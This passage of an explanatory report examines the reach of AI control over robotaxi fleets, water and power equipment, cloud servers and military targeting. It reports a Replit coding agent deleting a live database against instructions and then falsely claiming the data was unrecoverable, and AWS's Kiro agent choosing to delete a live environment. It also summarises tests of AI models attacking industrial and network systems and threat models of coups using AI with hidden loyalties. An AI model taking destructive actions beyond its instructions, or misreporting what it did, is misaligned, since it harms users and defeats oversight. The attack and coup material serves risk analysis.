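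Waymo decided that its cars should request confirmation less often. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began sending the whole fleet an update with information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This moves the cars from acting after approval towards acting alone. A growing fleet creates steady pressure in that direction, because each added car needs some human attention, and demand for that attention peaks when conditions are most unusual.

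Some of the work fell on people outside Waymo. At a city hearing in March, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that police and other responders had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance", as Gioino reports. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, with no visible trigger in the streets. The cars were part of Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 p.m. that they were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police blamed a "suspected system failure" and reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars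 from behind.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded when his car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The app showed the trip as still in progress, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic. The trip took nearly two hours instead of 20 minutes.

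Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the connection between the cars and Baidu's central computers had probably failed, rather than the driving software. This is an informed guess, as Baidu had given no explanation when Wang's article appeared. If Zhu is right, good driving software would not have prevented the stoppage, because all the cars depended on the same connection.

The cars then made the problem worse by stopping in live traffic lanes. Zhu argued that they should have pulled over to the roadside. Stopping in the lane is a tolerable fallback state (what a machine does when its controller fails or is unsure) for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars doing it together close roads, including those that recovery crews need.

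A few weeks later China suspended new permits for self-driving cars nationwide. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan. It limited how many cars the next shared fault could affect, but did not by itself make one less likely.

### Closed freeway lanes

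Waymo's trouble on freeways shows how hard it can be to remove a shared defect. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard, or both. If one car misreads a row of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. Human drivers also misread cones, but they are less likely to do so in the same way.

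Waymo restricted freeway driving in May and issued a recall for 3,871 cars. By 29 June it had updated all of them with software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It also made operational changes, such as keeping cars away from planned closures and giving remote assistants more ways to help.

The same kind of error came back in the autumn. Between 1 October and 6 November, cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. Waymo sent another update on 6 November. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, as Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

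On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department cited problems in construction zones and a car that had tried to pass police vehicles while they were deliberately slowing traffic. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not set a date for their return.

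The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five metropolitan areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept driving on ordinary streets. With one decision, an operator can stop thousands of cars from making a dangerous manoeuvre, which no authority could do with thousands of human drivers. The restriction was much narrower than China's because it stopped only the kind of driving that had gone wrong.

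On 19 November Waymo filed the two recalls that covered 4,488 cars each. The freeway recall still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it. An earlier recall, in May, dealt with floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

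Because every car runs the same driving software, a handful of incidents can lead to a recall of the entire fleet. The number of cars recalled shows how many the fault could affect, but it is a poor measure of how often the fault occurs or how much harm it does. Recalls on this scale therefore sound worse than the injury record suggests. Waymo has had repeated recalls while maintaining a low rate of serious crashes on city streets.

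### As fleets grow

If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars, a fault that stops a tenth of the fleet will stop 2,000. The effects of a fault that takes weeks to fix also grow with the fleet. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident, and in that time police issued 12 citations to its fleet of 3,067 cars. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 20,000 would have received about 78.

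One advantage of a larger fleet is that it encounters rare situations sooner, so engineers learn of defects earlier. But the total number of incidents stays down only if engineers also fix them faster, and the freeway recalls suggest that finding a working fix can take longer than finding the fault.

Operators can limit the damage by sending each update to a few cars first. Waymo does this, and it should catch faults that appear within hours. It did not catch the school-bus defect in a release dated 20 August, which was already in wide use when the first known incident happened a month later. Running two different driving programs in the same fleet would give more protection, since a mistake in one would often be absent from the other. But the engineers would have to teach every lesson twice, and would lose much of the benefit of copying.

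So far, each fault has affected only one company's cars. Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan did not affect Waymo's cars in Phoenix because the two companies use separate software and networks. If several manufacturers ran their cars, vans and delivery robots on the same general AI system, that separation would largely disappear, and one bad update, or one hijacker who controlled the updates, could affect all of them.

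## AI control of power, water, computing and other digital systems

Computers already control many of the pumps, circuit breakers and servers that provide power, water and computing services. Unlike cars, which have to be built before software can steer them, this equipment is already in place, so an AI system could gain control of it through a connection alone. The owner might grant that connection, or an intruder might take it. How far the system's commands would then reach depends a lot on whether they end at a physical machine or at another computer.

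### From a click to a pump

*Operational technology* means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment in plants, grids and pipelines. For example, a water company might have a pumping station a few kilometres from its control room. An operator clicks "start" next to pump 3 on a screen. A server turns the click into a message and sends it over the company's network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, sturdy computer at the station.

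Many times a second, the PLC reads its sensors, works through its program and sets its outputs. On its next pass it finds the request and checks it against conditions that an engineer wrote into the program, for example that the tank feeding the pump is not nearly empty. If the conditions hold, the PLC switches on a small current that closes a heavy-duty switch, which supplies power to the pump's motor. A sensor registers the rise in pressure, and the pump's symbol changes colour on the operator's screen. Opening a circuit breaker in a substation takes much the same steps, and the breaker's contacts separate within about a tenth of a second.

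A general AI system could replace the operator at the start of this chain without changing the rest. General models are too slow to keep a legged robot upright, but their slowness matters much less in a waterworks, because the pump needs only one command and the PLC handles everything that must happen quickly. Knowing which pump to start, and when, can still be difficult.

An AI system's reach through physical infrastructure grows slowly. A pump can move only so much water, however many commands it receives, and a company that wants another pump has to buy and install it. A command such as "Start pump 3" may also do something quite different in the next town, where another contractor wired the station and wrote the program.

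### From a console to thousands of servers

A cloud company rents out the computers in its data centres. The customer's administrator controls them remotely by signing in to a console, usually a web page or a program that accepts typed commands. Management software checks each request against the administrator's *role*, a list of the actions the account may take, and passes permitted requests on to the machines.

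Administrators of large services typically write a file that describes the service they want, including the number of servers, and management software starts or deletes servers until the service matches the file. To go from ten servers to ten thousand, an administrator adds three zeros to the number in the file. Nobody has to build, deliver or wire anything, because the servers are already installed. They are also nearly identical and accept the same commands, which the software sends in parallel, so each additional server adds almost nothing to the administrator's work.

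The customer still has to pay for added servers, the cloud company caps how much one account can rent, and data centres sometimes run out of free machines. These limits don't apply to deleting servers. A command that deletes ten thousand of the customer's existing servers needs no spare hardware and lowers the bill.

### Access that owners grant

Google let an AI system run physical equipment in its data centres years before today's general models existed. From 2016, a system built by its AI laboratory, DeepMind, recommended settings for the cooling plant, and staff decided whether to use them. In 2018, Google and DeepMind announced a version that issued the settings itself. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety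 limits. The data centre's ordinary control system then checked the settings against its own limits before applying them.

The AI system discarded settings whose effects it could not predict confidently. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and conventional rules would take over. Energy savings grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months. The system had moved from advising to acting alone, but only within boundaries that separate software enforced. It was also specialised and could only run cooling.

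Grid operators have been more cautious with newer AI, at least in the uses they have made public. By 2025 Britain's operator was using machine learning to forecast solar power, and California's planned to test a language model that would read equipment outage reports. Both uses are advisory. But the grid itself is already highly automated. Protective devices open breakers faster than a person could react, and conventional software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds.

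*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment that gave an AI agent authority to respond to suspected intrusions in an industrial network. The agent learned from 14 days of network traffic and uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to reboot a live process. That is little information on which to interrupt a plant, and a needless reboot could itself cause an accident.

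Cloud systems are run through commands that an AI agent can send directly, so owners have less to build before they can grant access. Some owners only let the agent find problems. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used general models to look for mistakes in the settings of its own research platform, as described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Others also let agents make changes, which has led to accidents.

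In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. According to The Decoder, employees told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

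Amazon denied that this was an AI failure. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing the commands. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Employees also described another outage involving a different AI tool, but Amazon denies that that outage affected AWS.

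The two accounts of the December outage can be reconciled. The role allowed Kiro to delete the live system, and according to the employees, Kiro decided to do so. An engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but one trying to fix a fault would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system. Since the outage, Amazon has required a colleague to review access to live systems. How well this works depends on whether colleagues have time for the reviews. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that several engineers said job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day.

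In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application, and the database held his records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly told him he could not recover the data, but he restored it from an earlier saved version. Replit then separated test databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores its user's instructions.

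### Access that intruders take

People have broken into power systems without AI. After months of preparation, Russian military hackers tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine's grid in October 2022 to coincide with a mass missile strike (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Several tests in 2026 examined how much of this work general AI systems can do themselves.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on industrial equipment in a laboratory. The models met all eight of the firm's attack goals and moved a robot arm within minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). In one case, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The models did not know the systems beforehand and adapted when something blocked them.

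However, the laboratory was isolated from any working plant, so the results cannot show how quickly a real plant's staff would have noticed and intervened. Moving a robot arm also falls far short of keeping control of a refinery or causing lasting damage to one. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells security services to the kind of organisation they are likely to worry.

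Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports on a test by the security company Frenos of how well ten AI models could plan attacks. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models did so in between 18 and 32 per cent. The best foreign model that anyone can download did so in 36 per cent. Frenos supplied information about the targets and no model carried out its plan, so these figures are weak evidence of how many attacks would work. Failed attacks can also do harm, because unexpected commands can disrupt industrial equipment, so an AI system that lacks the skill to control a water plant might still be able to stop it.

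On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies issued an advisory about attacks on industrial controllers made by Siemens. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the unidentified attackers were using programs written by AI, which greatly reduced the skill and time they needed. The agencies called this "an active threat" that could damage equipment and cause safety incidents. They judged that the attackers were probably still exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption.

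The advisory concerns people who use AI to write their tools, and it is not evidence that an AI system ran an attack by itself. It is still relevant to what an AI system could access. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, pointed out that most organisations with exposed controllers do not know they are exposed, because an outside supplier introduced the exposure. A utility could therefore wrongly believe that no AI system could reach its pumps.

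AISI tested whether models could take over Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, without human help. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

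AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but nobody to respond to an intrusion. It was small, had no real users and lacked recent security patches, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The missing security team may matter most, since an alert team would have a good chance of noticing an intrusion within 15 hours. However, AISI thought larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

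Zero Energy also had no pumps or breakers, so the test concerns control of computers only and does not show that the same models could operate the equipment those computers control. That limit is less reassuring for companies whose business consists mostly of computers, such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had already broken into in July 2026.

The same abilities also help defenders. Researchers at a US government laboratory had Anthropic's AI system Claude re-enact attacks on a model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic reports that, by the laboratory's estimate, this took three hours instead of several weeks. Fixing weaknesses is often slower, because many utilities are short of staff and cannot easily interrupt the supply to install an update.

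### One faulty file in 8.5 million computers

The widest-reaching computer failure of recent years began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the program that protects its customers' Windows computers. No AI or attacker was involved. The program runs deep inside Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. But they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

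CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This kept it from reaching more computers, but many that already had it crashed at every restart, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often in person. At 20 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would have taken about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of organisations shared the work, and after ten days CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

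CrowdStrike's faulty update spread to computers with almost no effort, but much of the repair required people. An AI system authorized to send such updates would have the same reach. CrowdStrike used to send this type of file to all its customers at once but now sends it in stages, as Waymo does with updates to its cars.

### A cascade across two countries

CrowdStrike's file crashed each computer separately. Failures can also cascade to machines that have nothing wrong with them, as happened in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

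Power plants disconnect from the grid when its voltage rises too high, because excess voltage can ruin their equipment. If a plant that disconnects was helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further, and some of the remaining plants then reach their own limits.

The first plants disconnected at 12:32, according to Digital Substation. More than 700 megawatts of solar generation in the province of Badajoz disconnected at once, and almost 1,000 megawatts more followed across five provinces within two seconds. The links to Morocco and France then failed. Automatic systems cut off some customers to rebalance the grid, but they acted too late. By 12:33:29 mainland Spain and Portugal had no power.

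ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including swings in the grid's voltage and power, gaps in voltage control and the rapid loss of generators. IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says* reports that the association's chair had earlier said nothing pointed to a cyberattack.

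A simple calculation shows why cascades are hard to foresee. Suppose that each disconnection causes *r* more on average. A single initial failure then leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … disconnections, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5, 10 if *r* is 0.9, and 100 if *r* is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the failures can continue until no plants are left. Real grids are less uniform, and *r* changes with the voltage, but the calculation shows how a grid can seem to work normally while it moves from a state in which a fault stays small to one in which the same fault spreads everywhere.

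The number of machines an AI system controls on a grid may therefore be a poor measure of how much disruption it could cause. Operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major component, and Digital Substation reports that the Spanish system met this standard on the morning of the blackout. The standard does not cover the loss of several components together, which a controller that commands many devices could cause by mistake, for instance by sending the same wrong setting to every solar farm in a region.

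Spain had its power back by 14:36 the next day, according to the timeline in WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*. The recovery took about 26 hours, roughly a thousand times as long as the collapse. The collapse was too fast for any operator to discuss and approve a response, so a rule that a person must approve each command could have helped only before the cascade began, while the voltage was unstable but the plants were still connected.

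### What limits the reach

Differences between systems limit how far one fault or intruder can spread. CrowdStrike's faulty update did not affect computers running macOS or Linux. Industrial equipment is even more varied, since plants use controllers from several manufacturers and often run programs written for a single site. For decades operators also isolated their control systems from other networks (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack*), but remote monitoring and maintenance have since connected many of them.

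The variety of equipment has also deterred attackers, because they needed specialist knowledge and a lot of patience. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that security experts see AI sharply lowering this barrier. A general AI system can learn about an unfamiliar controller much faster than most human intruders could. It would still have to deal with each plant's peculiarities, but it could run copies of itself to work on many plants at once. Varied equipment is therefore becoming a weaker defence against a capable intruder, though it remains a good one against a single bad update.

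Manual operation is harder for software to defeat. When hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. This works only if the utility still has manual switches and enough staff who know how to use them. It works best when few sites fail together, because crews can reach only so many at once. Official guidance on AI in operational technology therefore stresses human oversight and failsafes. Nobody can run a cloud service by hand, so administrators have to rely on backups that the AI system has no permission to delete.

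Some protection is purely physical. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands an AI system sends over the network, and a full water tower can supply a town for hours after the pumps stop. But much of the protection on modern grids comes from programmable devices, which an intruder might be able to reach.

Protecting each machine can make a failure spread, as it did in Spain, where plants that disconnected to avoid damage raised the voltage at those still connected. But plants that disconnect in time can usually start again. If the excess voltage had destroyed large transformers, repairs could have taken far longer than a day, because manufacturers often need more than a year to deliver a replacement.

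## AI in weapons and military targeting

Unlike the cars, pumps and servers described so far, weapons do harm when they work as intended, so an AI system that picks the wrong target can kill people without any fault in the missile. Armed forces already use AI widely to suggest targets, and more rarely to attack them without a person's further approval. Even when a person must approve each attack, mistakes can get through because AI can suggest targets much faster than people can check them.

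### From finding a target to assessing the damage

Military planners divide an attack into steps, a sequence they call the kill chain. AI now has some part in each step.

| Step | What AI does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches drone and satellite video and marks objects of interest | Decides where to look, and reviews what the software marks |
| Identify | Labels an object and combines the picture with radar, intercepted signals and documents | Confirms or rejects the label |
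| Decide | Ranks targets and proposes a weapon for each | Checks that the target is lawful and orders the strike |
| Strike | Steers some weapons to the target, and in a few cases selects it | Launches the weapon and usually picks the target |
| Assess | Brings up images from afterwards and can help spot changes | Judges what the strike hit and whom it killed |

American forces do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a program supplied by the US data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the process. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around each possible target in live video. An operator selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between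 eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project behind Maven, recalled that assembling data took 97 per cent of their time and left 3 per cent for analysis.

Maven's image recognition is specialised, but the system also uses general AI in the form of language models, which summarise documents, answer questions about the battlefield and look for patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that image recognition increased targeting speed tenfold and that language models increased it a further fivefold. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for these language tasks at the start of the Iran war, and a US government legal brief says that forces also used Elon Musk's Grok against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

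Maven still mostly makes recommendations, which reach a weapon only through the people who order and launch the strike. Those people need to be good at catching its mistakes. Pentagon data from 2024, quoted in Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS reports that Maven has improved a great deal since then, but evidence that it spares civilians is harder to find. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after its introduction, though that alone doesn't prove the software caused the rise.

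### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some are decades old. The Phalanx gun on warships can shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow, and Israel's Harpy drone circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Both are designed to detect targets that are easy to recognise and unlikely to be civilian.

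Newer drones use cameras, so they can attack many more kinds of target and make many more kinds of mistake. Ukrainian pilots commonly pick a target on a video screen and let the drone steer itself over the last stretch, because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. The drone is less autonomous than it looks in those final seconds, since a person has chosen the target.

Jamming also gives militaries a reason to let drones find targets on their own. A robotaxi that loses its connection can pull over, but a drone that abandons its mission whenever it loses its connection is useless against an enemy with jammers. A drone that finds its own target can carry on without a connection, but this removes the last person who could call off the attack.

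Poor recognition software has so far limited armies' use of automatic targeting. A Ukrainian developer told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company the outlet interviewed leaves the final decision to strike to a person. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not widespread (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

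If drones that identify targets with recognition software become widespread, a mistake in that software, such as taking an ambulance for an army lorry, would be shared by every drone running it. A correction couldn't reach drones that had already lost their connection.

### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Israel had conducted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after a month. That is an average of a little over 400 a day, less than half the first day's count.

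Maven multiplied what the armed forces could hit but did much less to help them make Iran give in, and there was no quick victory. By July the US commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military success.

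### The strike on the Minab school

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab on the war's first day. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

The accounts agree that the target data were old. US planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures showed newer walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that the military missed the analyst's note and that its systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

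Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blamed the people who compile target lists. The base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen long in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers should have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this account, more AI might have saved the school, because software comparing old and new pictures could have noticed the walls.

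CNN's sources described a different human failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officers ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg in September about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

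Palantir and the officials could both be right. A program that correctly displays an outdated record is working properly, but a planner who assumes that somebody has checked the record because it is on the screen is relying on the program too much. The September account deserves more weight than Albergotti's from March because it comes from people involved in the review. Still, it does not establish that an AI model selected the school, or that the strike would not have happened without Maven. Deadly targeting errors also happen without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

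The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but O'Connor reports that it had not done so by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. KEYT reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, received the findings of an independent investigation in April. An official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July.

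### How much time was there to check?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The time available to check each target depends on how many people share the work, which the Pentagon has not disclosed. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a celebrated targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These two staff sizes give a range. The table assumes that everyone works a 12-hour shift, with half the staff on duty at any time, and does nothing except check targets.

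| Staff | On duty at once | Working time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours |

The smallest team, 10 people working for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, has 14.4 person-minutes for each target. If two people must check each target independently, each has about seven minutes. That may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher, but it is hardly enough to find out who has moved into a building since the last survey.

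These figures overstate the time pressure for targets that planners had prepared in advance, as they had for the first day of a planned attack. The Minab site had been on file for years, so a lack of time on 28 February can't explain why its record was wrong, though it might help explain why nobody wanted to reopen old records when a thousand were due at once.

Better checking would have been feasible. Spending two hours on each of 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 167 people working one 12-hour shift. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people under President Biden for a programme to reduce civilian harm, and argues that the school strike was the kind of mistake the programme was meant to prevent.

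Without such checks, a faster system can cause more harm even if it is more accurate. As an example with hypothetical error rates, if planners without AI strike 100 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong, they make two mistaken strikes a day. If AI halves the error rate but raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day, mistaken strikes rise to ten. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the most important factor is whether anyone checks the result afterwards. This assessment is the only step in the kill chain that can reveal the real error rate.

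### Nuclear command and simulated crises

Governments have been more explicit about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then. Other countries have no way to check whether a government keeps to these declarations.

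The 2022 wording is broader because it covers the information that leaders receive as well as the decision itself. That difference could matter in a crisis. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. A leader with a few minutes to decide depends on such judgements, so an AI system that interpreted the warning could heavily influence the decision even if a person still gave the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) therefore includes "nuclear-adjacent systems" among the uses that need stricter approval, independent review and records that auditors can check.

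Researchers have used simulated crises to study what advice language models might give. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models of that time each play all eight countries in a fictional world, choosing actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely, so it would not be a sensible choice for advising a government.

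In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead fictional nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model chose to surrender or make a major concession. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

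These results are weak evidence about real crises. The games put the models in a nuclear confrontation with many nuclear options and caused no real deaths, so the models may have treated the exercise as a strategy game. Payne had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a different crisis game. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models. Newer models have since replaced all those Payne tested.

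The deadline result is the most useful because it suggests that a model could seem cautious in a test without a deadline and then give quite different advice when time is short, which is when a government would be most tempted to rely on it. Anyone testing a model for this kind of work would need to vary the time pressure as well as the crisis.

### Armies that need fewer people

A ruler who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The soldiers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

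*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse. It describes three ways a small group could use this to seize power. A head of state could openly deploy military AI loyal to one person, a developer could build in a secret loyalty that survives testing, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup. The military wouldn't have to be fully automated. Small forces have often succeeded in coups because the rest of the army preferred not to start a civil war.

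One objection is that soldiers were never a dependable check. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and carried out the order. This weakens the argument, but even unreliable soldiers make an illegal order risky, because the person giving it can't know in advance how many will obey.

AI systems might also be better than soldiers at refusing an order to fire on a crowd, because designers could build them to refuse every time, while a frightened conscript may obey. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require that AI systems follow the law, be audited for hidden loyalties and be controlled by several people. But the people who set those requirements may be the ones who would benefit from a coup. Governments can also react against limits set by a supplier. According to CSIS, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic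 a "Supply Chain Risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

Maven may let 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000, but armies still need many people to fuel aircraft, guard bases and repair drones, and a long war also depends on the industry that replaces lost weapons. After a coup, a ruler would also need tax collectors and engineers to govern, and they could strike. Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI much more capable than what existed when they wrote. Their argument gives a reason to settle who controls military AI before the number of soldiers falls, though it doesn't show that such a coup is close.

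### The rules on autonomous weapons

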